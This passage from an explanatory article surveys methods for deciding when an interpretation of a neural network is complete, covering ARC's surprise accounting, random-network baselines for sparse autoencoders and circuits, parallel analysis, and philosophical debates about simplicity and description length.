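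The same thing happened in the proofs. A model's attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. Gross and colleagues removed the strongest patterns from each matrix, and what remained looked like noise. For one model, they multiplied these remainders together and found that they could change the difference between two attention scores by at most 1.85. When they bounded each remainder separately and multiplied the bounds, they could guarantee only that the change was below 2,732.

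A cleverer method lowered the bound to 5.67, but it still required multiplying some of the matrices. A version that avoided this gave a bound of 97. Using that version in the proof cut the guaranteed accuracy for this model from 64% to 29%.

Gross and colleagues call such errors structureless, because nobody has a short description of why they cancel. They suspect that many of these errors have no description a person could understand. If so, better interpretability research would not remove the problem. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens.

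### Assuming no structure until someone finds it

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, has chosen this second route. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that proofs will not scale to large networks because it is very hard to prove that structure is absent. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but 1/10 is still the best guess because nobody has found a pattern that favours any digit.

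ARC calls an estimate of this kind a heuristic explanation. The researcher assumes that quantities are unrelated until someone points out a connection, then revises the estimate. If one neuron detects curves and passes its signal to a later neuron, the researcher can assume that no third neuron cancels the signal, whereas in a proof they would have to rule that out.

Wu's *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (2024) applied the idea to a model that finds the largest of ten numbers. The argument roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the errors instead of bounding them. It predicted that the model would assign the right answer an average probability of 0.99992, and the true figure was 0.99990. The cubic proof for models with ten inputs guaranteed an accuracy of only 91%.

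However, the estimate comes without a guarantee. Wu also repeated the calculation for 100 versions of the model with random noise added to the weights. On average, the estimate was about 2.5 percentage points too high, which is more dangerous in a safety test than an estimate that is too low.

### Surprise accounting

ARC grades heuristic explanations in bits. An event with probability p has a surprise of −log₂ p bits, the same formula as for code length, and

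total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first term counts the things in the explanation that could have been otherwise and happened to work out. The second measures how surprising the behaviour still is to someone who knows the explanation. The two terms correspond to the length of a proof and the looseness of its bound, but both are in bits, so a researcher can add them, as in a two-part code. ARC notes that the total resembles BIC.

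ARC demonstrates the method on a circuit with eight true/false inputs. Its two halves receive the same inputs, and each half combines them through seven AND or OR gates, with NOT gates on some of the wires. A final gate combines the two results. The arrangement looks random, yet the output is TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

**No explanation.** Each of the 256 outputs could have been TRUE or FALSE, so the surprise is 256 bits.

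**The final gate is an OR.** An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three times out of four. Noticing that the gate is an OR rather than an AND adds 1 bit, and the surprise of the outputs falls to 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or 106.25 bits.

**The NOT gates follow a pattern.** Every wire in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. In the first layer, exactly one wire of each pair has a NOT gate, and in later layers either both have one or neither does. There are 15 pairs, so the pattern adds 15 bits. Corresponding signals therefore start out as exact opposites. At each later layer, this opposition persists if the two corresponding gates have different types and disappears on average if they have the same type. Because the types are still unknown, the correlation halves at each layer, from −1 to −0.125 at the final gate. The chance of TRUE rises slightly, to 0.78125.

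**The AND and OR gates follow a pattern too.** Wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. This adds 7 bits, one for each pair of gates. By De Morgan's laws, "not (a and b)" is the same as "(not a) or (not b)", so the bottom half computes the opposite of the top half. One of the two must be true, so the outputs are no longer surprising at all.

| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
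|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The pattern of NOT gates adds 15 bits and saves 15.08, a net saving of only 0.08 bits. A researcher who required every step to save at least one bit would have stopped at 107.25 bits and missed the explanation with 23 bits.

The order of the steps also matters. ARC does not do this calculation, but by the same method, if the researcher noticed the pattern of AND and OR gates first, that pattern alone would save nothing, because random NOT gates would make the two halves agree as often as they disagree. The total would rise by 7 bits to 114.25. If the researcher had already noticed the pattern of NOT gates, the same 7 bits would reduce the total by 84. Judging components one at a time can lead a researcher to reject a part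 that is essential in combination with another. The same could happen when researchers prune a circuit graph or decide whether to add a feature to an SAE.

### Explaining this circuit or describing its outputs

Surprise accounting closely resembles MDL, but ARC's researchers distinguish the two by their purpose. MDL selects a model for some data, while surprise accounting evaluates an explanation of an existing model. If we treat the circuit's 256 outputs as the data, MDL will select a much simpler model that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE. This model describes the behaviour perfectly in very few bits, but it doesn't explain why a circuit with 15 AND and OR gates behaves that way.

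MDL comes closer if the data are the circuit's gates instead of its outputs, much as Gauderis and colleagues encode a network instead of its answers. Specifying a circuit of this shape takes 45 bits, one for each AND or OR gate and one for each wire that might have a NOT. Someone who knows the pattern needs only 22. The 23 bits saved equal the surprise of the best explanation. But a shorter description of the gates would still leave out the last step of the argument, that two opposite halves joined by an OR always give TRUE.

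### Comparing surprise with optimisation

The total of 23 bits suggests a way to tell when an explanation is finished. About one random circuit of this shape in 2²³, or 8.4 million, follows the whole pattern. Someone who generated random circuits and kept the first one that followed the pattern would have applied about 23 bits of optimisation, enough to account for 23 bits of surprise. An explanation with a total of 107 bits would leave 84 bits unaccounted for. That is too much to attribute to luck, so the explanation must have missed some structure.

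ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, turns this comparison into a definition, under which a researcher fully understands a model when the total surprise is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select it. The rule needs no penalty λ or tolerance ε, because it counts both kinds of surprise equally and bases the limit on how the network was selected rather than on what a researcher considers acceptable.

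Full understanding in this sense does not require a reason for everything. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a circuit with 100 input bits, of which only the first ten affect the output. The circuit outputs 1 for 49% of the 1,024 combinations of those ten bits. A good explanation includes the fact that the other 90 bits make no difference. But there is no reason why the share is 49% rather than 50%, and the only way to find the share is to run all 1,024 cases.

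### Models with 10, 32 and 432 parameters

AlgZoo is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC has spent the most time on a family of recurrent networks, which read a sequence one number at a time and whose task is to output the position of the second-largest number.

| Parameters | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | Accuracy of ARC's hand-built version | ARC's assessment |
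|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | 100% | Fully understood |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% | More or less understood |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | 99% | Not understood |

With two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. The smallest model chooses between the positions by the sign of a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where x₀ and x₁ are the numbers. The coefficients a₀ and a₁ are positive, and their values depend on which of six regions the input is in. In four of the regions, the model is always right as long as the correct coefficient is larger. In the other two, the coefficients have to be almost equal, and in the trained model they differ by about one part in 2,048. From this difference, ARC calculated an error rate of about one in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

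The surprise of the explanation comes from the facts that ARC had to check:

- the signs of the ten parameters, and whether each of four of them is larger or smaller than 1 in magnitude: 14 bits
- which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in four regions: 4 bits
- that a₀ and a₁ agree to one part in 2¹¹ in two regions: 22 bits

The total is about 40 bits, and almost no surprise remains once these facts are known. ARC considers it plausible that training applied about 40 bits of optimisation, since it probably had to make a₀ and a₁ nearly equal. ARC therefore regards the model as fully understood.

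Checking every region does not extend to larger models. The number of regions grows exponentially with sequence length, so the surprise would soon exceed the number of bits in the weights. For the 32-parameter model, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks.

The model with 432 parameters has 16 neurons, and ARC worked out what five of them do. One, for example, tracks the largest number seen so far, not counting the most recent. Most of the other 11 have many strong connections and are harder to separate. ARC also used approximations without accounting for their errors, which grow as the neurons become more complex. ARC built a better model by hand from the same idea. That model has 22 neurons, and most of the trained network's neurons have no known counterpart in it, so knowing a good way to do the task was not enough to understand how the trained network does it.

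ARC invited others to try, and at least two people have made progress. One described the activity of four neurons almost perfectly in terms of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, but did not examine ten of the others. Another, Keane, found that the network makes no mistakes if all inputs except the two largest are set to zero, and that removing almost any part of the network badly reduces its accuracy. Keane then worked out which neurons are active at each step, which makes the rest of the calculation linear and much easier to analyse. Neither person has yet estimated the network's accuracy from its weights, as ARC requires of an explanation.

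ARC now concentrates on the easier goal of estimating a network's accuracy from its weights at least as precisely as one could by running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computation. For the model with 432 parameters, 10,000 random inputs would typically give the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC would regard matching this as a major breakthrough.

So far, this approach has succeeded mainly with untrained networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from May 2026, reports estimates that clearly beat sampling for wide networks with random weights. In June 2026, ARC announced a contest to improve these methods, which break down as networks get deeper. AIcrowd, which co-organises the contest, calls the same task for trained networks "remarkably hard".

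### The reference class

The surprise of an explanation depends on what else could have happened. In the Boolean circuit, noticing the OR gate adds one bit because ARC assumes that every gate is either an AND or an OR. If all 16 possible two-input gates had been equally likely, identifying the final gate would have added 4 bits, and the pattern of AND and OR gates would have added 28 instead of 7. This would have raised the best explanation's total from 23 bits to 47.

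ARC calls the set of alternatives a reference class, and its researchers acknowledge that the choice of class is somewhat arbitrary and the problem unresolved. They would also like to allow explanations that combine several reference classes, or that use subjective ones without a precise probability for each alternative. This would make the method more flexible but also give researchers more ways to reach a low total.

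The choice of reference class affects the stopping rule less than it affects the total, provided that both sides use the same class. If the alternatives are circuits with 16 kinds of gate, finding one that follows the pattern also takes 47 bits of optimisation, so the explanation still passes. For a trained network, the distribution of weights before training might seem a natural reference class, but a researcher would have to calculate how likely each fact in the explanation was under that distribution.

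### Measuring optimisation

It is also hard to know how many bits of optimisation a training run has applied. The number of bits in the weights is an upper limit, but it can be far too high. At 32 bits per parameter, the limit for AlgZoo's smallest model is 320 bits, so an explanation with 300 bits of surprise would pass, as would the one with 40. ARC judged 40 bits to be about right by considering what training probably had to achieve, without measuring the optimisation applied.

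By ARC's definition, an almost perfect prediction can come from an unfinished explanation. Wu's estimate was off by only 0.00002, but Wu strongly suspected that the surprise of the argument, which had not been added up, exceeded the budget. The budget would be roughly the number of parameters, about 8,500 for this model, and lower if the model's behaviour is not sensitive to their exact values.

ARC hopes to follow a network's structure as training creates it instead of reconstructing it afterwards. One reason is that a program's workings can probably be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody could recover them from the finished code in a reasonable time. According to a 2026 overview of ARC's research, the organisation does not yet have any non-trivial example of identifying structure that it fully understands.

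### Lookup tables

A lookup table counts as a full explanation if no other explanation has a lower total surprise. This is reasonable for the network that memorised 1,000 arbitrary answers, because training had to put about as many bits into the weights as the table contains.

The result is less reasonable when the budget is only an upper limit. If the earlier network that answers yes when an odd number of its inputs are on has 100 weights of 32 bits each, the limit is 3,200 bits. A table of all 1,024 answers, at one bit each, would pass, and a researcher who stopped there would miss the 30-bit rule.

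An explanation that passes a well-measured test may still be useless to a human reader. ARC expects that an explanation of a large network could be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself. It intends such explanations for algorithms that estimate how often a network will fail, so a network could count as fully understood even if no person could follow the explanation.

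## Keeping only the components that beat chance

Penalties, tolerances and budgets in bits all require someone to decide how much a component must contribute. A researcher can instead run the same procedure where there is nothing to find, to measure how much components contribute by chance. They then keep only the components that contribute more than that.

### How many factors to keep

Psychologists have used this approach since the 1960s in factor analysis, which explains many correlated test scores by a few underlying abilities, or factors. Each possible factor has an eigenvalue, calculated from the correlations, which measures how much of the variation in the scores the factor accounts for. Six tests give six eigenvalues that add up to 6. If the tests were unrelated, every eigenvalue calculated from the whole population would be exactly 1. An early rule, the Kaiser criterion, therefore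 keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1.

In a sample, however, unrelated tests correlate slightly by chance, and some eigenvalues exceed 1 even if there are no factors to find. Horn (1965), in *A rationale and test for the number of factors in factor analysis*, proposed using random numbers to estimate this excess. Statisticians now call the method parallel analysis. It has four steps:

1. Calculate the eigenvalues of the real data and sort them from largest to smallest.
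2. Do the same for random data with equally many people and tests.
3. Repeat step 2 many times, and average the largest eigenvalues, the second-largest, and so on.
4. Starting with the largest, keep factors until a real eigenvalue fails to exceed its random counterpart.

The following table illustrates the method with invented figures for 200 people and six tests.

| Factor | Eigenvalue in real data | Average eigenvalue in random data |
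|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.40 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 1.04 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.77 |

The Kaiser criterion keeps two factors, while parallel analysis keeps one. In Horn's own example, which had 297 people and 65 measures of ability, the Kaiser criterion gave 16 factors and parallel analysis gave 9, according to McArdle's commentary for Psychometrika.

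A popular variant shuffles the real data instead of generating random numbers. Shuffling each test's scores separately among the people destroys the correlations between tests but keeps the scores. *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017) describes a version that uses 19 shuffles by default and keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than the corresponding one in every shuffle. If the real data had no structure, they would be like a twentieth shuffle, so their largest eigenvalue would be the highest of the 20 only 5% of the time.

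A factor that fails may still be real. *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (Dobriban, 2017) proved that in certain models parallel analysis reliably selects large factors but not smaller ones. One reason is shadowing, in which a large factor hides a smaller one. In the table, the first factor takes up 2.40 of the total of 6, leaving an average of 0.72 for the other five. The second factor is well above that average, but parallel analysis compares it with random data in which no large factor has used up part of the total. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) reports that even improved versions of the method are sensitive to large signals.

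The threshold also depends on the sample size. With a million people instead of 200, all the random eigenvalues would be very close to 1, and the second factor would pass. Adding still more people would hardly change the threshold.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

A neural network with random weights is the counterpart of shuffled data. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on trained and random versions of the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. For two of the random versions, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. One of these kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input, and the other randomised them too. The third random version was the network before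 training. As a control, they gave the trained network a new random vector for every token, even when a token was repeated.

They sampled 100 features from each SAE. A language model wrote a label for each feature, then used the label to judge whether marked words in other text had activated the feature. In the largest network, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest networks, the trained version scored more clearly above the random one. The SAEs' reconstruction scores were also similar in many settings.

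A random network has learned nothing about language, but its input already has structure. Suppose the input is a sum of a few patterns, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the patterns' directions and z is mostly zeros. A layer that multiplies x by a random matrix W produces

Wx = (WD)z

Multiplying a sum of a few patterns by random weights gives a sum of the same patterns in new directions, so a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can still find them. In experiments on artificial data, random networks also seemed to make activations sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open which of these two effects matters more.

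The features themselves did differ. In the untrained network, one feature responded to the word "papers" and another to "trainers", while a feature in the trained network responded to phrases about economic development. Features that respond to a single word are easy to label, so they score well. Heap and colleagues measured this difference with the entropy of the tokens that activated each feature, which is higher if the feature responds to many different tokens. This entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained networks but not in the random ones. The trained network also had features that responded to many tokens and still had accurate labels.

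Comparison with a random network limits how many features a researcher can credit to training. Suppose 9,000 of an SAE's 16,000 features have accurate labels, but 8,000 do in an SAE trained on a random network. On the basis of accurate labels, the researcher can then credit only about 1,000 features to training. That number might be higher with a measure on which random networks do badly, such as one that also requires features to respond to a wide range of tokens.

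### Random parts inside the SAE

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the SAE instead of the network. They trained SAEs with 73,728 features on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and kept some weights at or near their random starting values. The table covers one SAE design with an L0 of 160. The probing column shows the accuracy of classifying text from a single feature, where guessing scores 0.50. The editing column shows how well changing features can alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others.

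| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Feature directions kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Feature directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that random baselines match trained SAEs, but no single baseline does so on every measure. Their headline score of 0.69 for probing comes from the SAE with fixed directions, while the 0.73 for editing comes from the one whose directions stay near their starting values. Across several layers, two language models and two SAE designs, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They were also significantly better at probing in 21 of the 30 and at editing in 20. Trained SAEs usually beat chance, though often only slightly, and a researcher still has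 to decide whether a small advantage is enough.

The best baseline is also only partly random. Each feature direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start r. For any direction u perpendicular to r, the direction 0.8r + 0.6u meets this condition and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with u. A random direction in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space would typically have a similarity of about 0.02 with u. If u is a real feature of the network, the baseline can therefore learn a good deal about it, so its high scores are weaker evidence against trained SAEs than they seem.

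### Random circuits

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues tested six circuits that earlier researchers had described. Two were in small networks compiled from known programs, so the correct circuit was known. Two more were in GPT-2 small. One of these completes sentences with the right name, and the other completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. The last two were in toy transformers. One, the induction circuit, continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, and the other completes the documentation of Python functions.

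They devised three strict tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model outscore each other about equally often.
- Independence: once the circuit is removed, the scores of what remains are unrelated to the full model's scores.
- Minimality: the circuit has no unnecessary connections.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | pass | pass | pass |
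| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| Names | fail | fail | fail |
| Later year | fail | fail | fail |

The minimality test closely resembles parallel analysis. To find out how much an unnecessary connection affects the score, Shi and colleagues added a random path to the circuit, removed one of that path's connections and recorded the change. They did this 10,000 times for each GPT-2 circuit. A connection counts as unnecessary if its effect is clearly no larger than 90% of these random effects. About half the connections in the later-year circuit and about 20% of those in the names circuit could be removed without making the circuits less faithful to the model.

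The two GPT-2 circuits failed all three tests, but each matched the model more closely than random circuits did, even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model's connections.

Parallel analysis drops a factor unless it beats chance, whereas the minimality test keeps a connection unless there is strong evidence against it. The equivalence test also passes a circuit unless it detects a difference, so passing is easier with a small data set. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real difference.

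### Explanations as estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends this kind of testing to explanations in general. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis tested many spots in the salmon's brain without correcting for chance results, so some spots seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures.

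The paper treats an explanation as an estimate, and three choices define what it estimates:

- μ, the questions the explanation has to answer and how often each comes up. An example is what the network would output if a certain attention head were switched off.
- 𝓔, the class of explanations the researcher admits, such as all circuits with at most 50 heads.
- D, the measure of error.

The risk of an explanation e is its average error over the questions:

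L(e) = average over q from μ of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

This is the misfit of the earlier formulas, with the choices behind it written out. The residual risk is the lowest L(e) that any explanation in the class can reach. An explanation may have a large misfit because the researcher failed to find a better one or because the class contains none. The residual risk is high only in the second case. For example, the irreducible loss of 20% in the scaling law for GPT-4 is an estimate of the residual risk for SAEs with 32 active features.

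Enlarging the class of allowed explanations can lower the residual risk but never raise it, and the risk reaches zero if the class includes the network itself. A low risk does not show that an explanation is the only one, since two redundant pathways can each account for the same behaviour.

### The randomisation test

To test whether an explanation's score T beats chance, a researcher applies the same method to B random networks and calculates

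p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least T) / (B + 1)

With B random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), because the real network is counted along with them. This is 0.048 with 20 random networks and 0.0099 with 100.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's activations. One set of probes used the activations of BERT, an older language model, to predict whether film reviews were positive. The probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layer in 100 random versions of BERT. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only the probes on the middle layers beat those on the random networks.

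Testing every feature of an SAE in this way would take far more random networks. With 16,000 features, the usual correction for multiple tests divides the 5% threshold by 16,000, and p can be that small only with about 320,000 random networks. Comparing each feature with the best feature from each random network takes far fewer. With 19 random networks, the chance of claiming even one feature is then 5% if the trained network is no different from them. Weaker features will fail this test, however, like the small factors in parallel analysis.

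Running the networks on more text does little to lower the threshold, unlike with AIC and BIC. Scores differ between random networks because their weights differ, and more text does not remove that variation.

### What the random network keeps

The result depends on what the researcher randomises. In another experiment from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance. When the researchers kept the embeddings and randomised the layers above them, this fell to about 38% by the last layer. Probes on the trained layers did slightly better than those on the embeddings, and by the final layers they did significantly better than probes on the randomised layers.

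Because the random networks kept the trained embeddings, this comparison measures only what the layers add. If the embeddings had been random too, it would also have included any geographic information in the trained embeddings. Researchers can also reset a single block of layers, rotate the activations, shuffle the labels or use a partly trained network, and each choice tests a different claim.

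A component can also belong in an explanation without beating a random network. For example, a feature that responds to the token "Mary" could easily appear in a random network, but a network that completes a sentence with "Mary" has to represent that name somehow. Dropping the feature because it fails to beat chance could therefore make the explanation less complete.

The test doesn't limit how much an explanation may leave out, either. Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. The SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all common. Even if every feature those three designs recovered beat chance, more than 90% of the features would be missing.

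## Is the choice of penalty arbitrary?

Even if every part of an explanation beats chance, the explanation may leave out most of what the network does. A researcher therefore needs some other reason to stop adding parts at one point and not at another. A sceptic could argue that no such reason exists:

1. To measure the size of an explanation, a researcher has to choose a language, a code or a unit to count in.
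2. To weigh size against misfit, the researcher has to choose an exchange rate or a tolerance.
3. Nothing in the network determines either choice.

If so, researchers choose, rather than discover, how many parts to leave unexplained. Current practice fits this description. For example, when Ameisen and colleagues drew a graph with 55 nodes, they implicitly set a penalty for each node but did not justify its size. There are serious replies to all three premises, though some are stronger than others.

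### How language affects size

Leask and colleagues gave the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Suppose one researcher labels its features with six words, one for each colour and each shape, and another uses nine words, one for each combination. If the words in a vocabulary are equally common, each takes log₂ 6, or 2.6, bits in the six-word vocabulary and log₂ 9, or 3.2, bits in the nine-word one. Ignoring the bits for "and" and "or", two labels have these lengths:

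| Label | Bits with six words | Bits with nine words |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | 2.6 | 9.5 |
| Blue square | 5.2 | 3.2 |

"Blue" is a simpler label than "blue square" in the six-word vocabulary, but in the nine-word vocabulary "blue" has to be written as "blue square or blue circle or blue triangle", so "blue square" is simpler.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the same point with an invented word. An object is "grue" if it is green and first examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. "Bleen" swaps green and blue in that definition. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" seems simpler than "all emeralds are grue" because the definition of "grue" mentions a date. But people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", as grue if first examined before the date and bleen otherwise.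 Which hypothesis is shorter therefore depends on the language, although both fit all the evidence so far and they make different predictions about emeralds first examined after the date.

The same problem arises with labels for features. If researchers test a feature only on texts of up to 128 tokens, the label "French" fits the results no better than "French in the first 128 tokens and German after that". Testing on longer texts would distinguish these two labels, but any finite set of tests leaves other pairs that it can't distinguish. There is also no reason to expect a network's categories to have short English names. For example, the feature labelled as negative contractions with "n't" responded to "can't" but not to "won't", which is awkward to describe in English.

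Philosophers have proposed many measures of simplicity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* has sections on six of them, including Goodman's, and a section on whether simplicity is a unified concept.

### The invariance theorem

The best-known reply is that the choice of language makes only a limited difference. Let K₁(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints x in one programming language, and K₂(x) the length in another. If both languages are universal, meaning that one can write any computation in them, then

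|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ C

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains that C depends on the two languages but not on x. The theorem holds because anyone can run a program from one language in the other by adding an interpreter. C is roughly the length of the longer of the two interpreters.

In the colour example, someone with the six-word vocabulary can define all nine combinations using 18 words, or 47 bits, and then use the other researcher's code. Definitions in the opposite direction also take 18 words, or 57 bits. If both researchers may add definitions, neither's description is ever more than about 57 bits longer than the other's. That difference hardly matters for a text of a million bits, but the limit is no help for a single label, since the two lengths for "blue" differ by only 7 bits.

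Changing the language can lengthen one explanation by up to C and shorten another by up to C, so the gap between them can change by up to 2C. The shorter explanation is certain to remain shorter only if it was shorter by more than 2C. A difference of a million bits is usually enough.

Deciding where to stop, however, means comparing an explanation with the same explanation plus one more part, and the two may differ by only a few bits. In the example with a rule and its exceptions, adding another rule raised the total from 178 bits to 191. An interpreter for a practical programming language usually takes at least hundreds of bits, so the theorem cannot guarantee that a difference of 13 bits will remain after a change of language.

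The theorem also covers only shortest programs, which nobody can find in general, so it gives no guarantee for the codes researchers use. For example, if the researcher with six words could not define new ones, a list of 1,000 blue squares would take about 5,170 bits instead of 3,170, and the difference would grow with each additional entry.

The premise about language is therefore weak when one explanation is far shorter than another, but it remains strong for deciding whether to add one more part, which is the decision that matters most here.

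### A code for a particular reader

A researcher could instead choose the language to suit the people who will read the explanation. Gauderis and colleagues suggest a code that gives short descriptions to structures people find easy. Facts about readers would then determine whether a vocabulary should have a word for "blue" or for "blue square". The size of an explanation would depend on the reader, but it would not be arbitrary.

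Gauderis and colleagues point out that a researcher can use such a code in the hope that the network's structure will be easy to understand, without assuming that it will be. As with the luckiness functions of refined MDL, the description is longer than necessary if the structure turns out to be hard to understand, but the worst-case guarantees still hold.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanations theory-laden because the best one depends on the concepts and expectations the reader starts with. This applies even to sparse autoencoders, which seem to learn their features without human guidance. Anyone who uses one assumes that the network represents concepts as directions and that few concepts are active at once.

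If we measure an explanation's size by the effort needed to read it, the choice of language becomes an empirical question. That question is still mostly unanswered, because there is no established way to measure this effort, which depends on the reader.

### Observers with limited computing power

Readers also differ from the ideal receiver of a coded message in how much they can calculate. Finzi and colleagues define a measure for observers with a limited amount of computing power, which they call epiplexity. They consider every program P that can assign a probability to the data X within T steps, and find the one that minimises

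|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and E denotes an average over the possible data. This is a two-part code with a time limit. The length of the best program is the epiplexity, or the structure that the observer can extract. The other term is the time-bounded entropy, which is the part that looks random to this observer.

Pseudorandom number generators show why the time limit matters. Suppose a generator turns a secret seed of 100 bits into a string of a million bits. An observer with unlimited time could try every seed, then describe the string by giving the generator and the right seed. Finzi and colleagues prove that such strings have almost the maximum entropy and almost no epiplexity for observers whose running time grows only as a polynomial in the length of the seed.

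Limited computing power can also give an observer more structure to learn. In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off according to a few simple rules. An observer with unlimited time needs only the rules and the starting grid, but one with less time does better to learn which shapes emerge and how they move. A person studying a neural network is in a similar position, because the weights determine everything the network does but don't help someone who cannot work through the calculation.

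Epiplexity implies that an explanation should describe the structure captured by the best program and leave the rest unexplained. But someone still has to choose the programming language, the time limit and the data. Finzi and colleagues note that epiplexity typically grows with the size of the dataset, because more data reveal finer patterns. They estimate it in two ways, both by training neural networks, and the two estimates differ but often rank datasets similarly.

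Epiplexity was designed to compare datasets, not explanations, and a neural network with a computing budget may be a poor substitute for a human reader. Its advantage is that it makes one of the choices explicit, because a researcher can ask how much computation the reader can do instead of asking what is simple.

### Choices hidden in the bits

Minimum description length addresses the premise about exchange rates by measuring misfit and size in the same unit, bits. But the number of bits of misfit depends on other choices: how precisely the message must reproduce the data, how the researcher measures error, and how much data the message covers.

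Whether a feature is worth including can depend on the precision required. Suppose an explanation leaves an error with a variance of 0.01 in each of GPT-2 small's 768 activations, and a group of extra features could remove it at 200 bits per token. Fel and colleagues' formula gives 53 bits per token for correcting the error if the tolerated error is 0.1, so the features are not worth adding. Lowering the tolerated error to 0.001 raises the correction to 1,328 bits per token, which makes the features worth adding.

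The measure of error can have the same effect. Suppose leaving out a part lowers the probability of the network's top-ranked next word from 0.9 to 0.8. The receiver needs a correction if the message has to convey the probabilities, but not if it only has to convey which word ranks highest.

The amount of data matters because corrections add up. GPT-2 small's weights take roughly 2 billion bits. If an explanation needs one bit of correction per token, after 2 billion tokens the corrections alone are as long as the weights. For any longer text, sending the whole network takes fewer bits than sending the explanation and its corrections. A researcher who encodes enough text will therefore reject every explanation that leaves a fixed amount unexplained per token.

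Some tasks settle all three choices. When a network adds two whole numbers from 0 to 99, each answer is right or wrong, and a message can list every mistake among the 10,000 possible inputs, so nobody has to choose a precision or a sample size. The premise about exchange rates is therefore false for this task, at least if every input counts equally, and researchers only have to choose the language for stating the rules. The premise still holds for open-ended text, because researchers choose the exchange rate indirectly when they set up the code.

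### Simplicity as a means to accurate prediction

Philosophers of science have debated a similar question, called the curve-fitting problem. Any set of data points is compatible with many curves. On the traditional view, the data do not indicate what form the curve should take, so scientists have to rely on simplicity, prior probabilities or a background theory.

Forster and Sober (1994), in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories*, argue against this view using Akaike's theorem, the basis of AIC. They hold that simplicity is valuable because a family of curves with fewer adjustable parameters is less able to fit the accidents of a particular sample. If the aim is accurate prediction, the size of the penalty follows from the theorem and does not depend on taste. They also argue that the same result helps explain why scientists prefer unified theories to ad hoc ones.

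The main criticism is that their solution only moves the problem to an earlier choice. To apply AIC, someone must first decide how to describe the hypotheses, and the number of parameters may depend on that description, just as "grue" looks simple in one language and complicated in another. Choosing a hypothesis would then require first choosing a way of conceptualising the world.

Part of this criticism has a good answer. The quantity in Akaike's theorem that is loosely called the "number of adjustable parameters" does not depend on the language used to describe a model. For example, a researcher can describe a car's motion by its speed or by the time it takes per kilometre. The family of possible motions is the same either way, so it overfits to the same degree and receives the same penalty.

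But the theorem does not determine which families to compare. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" have no adjustable parameters and fit the evidence equally well, so AIC gives them the same score. A researcher could also pick the best-fitting curve after seeing the data and present it as a family with no adjustable parameters. Circuits that keep a network's original weights raise the same difficulty, because AIC adds no penalty for their size.

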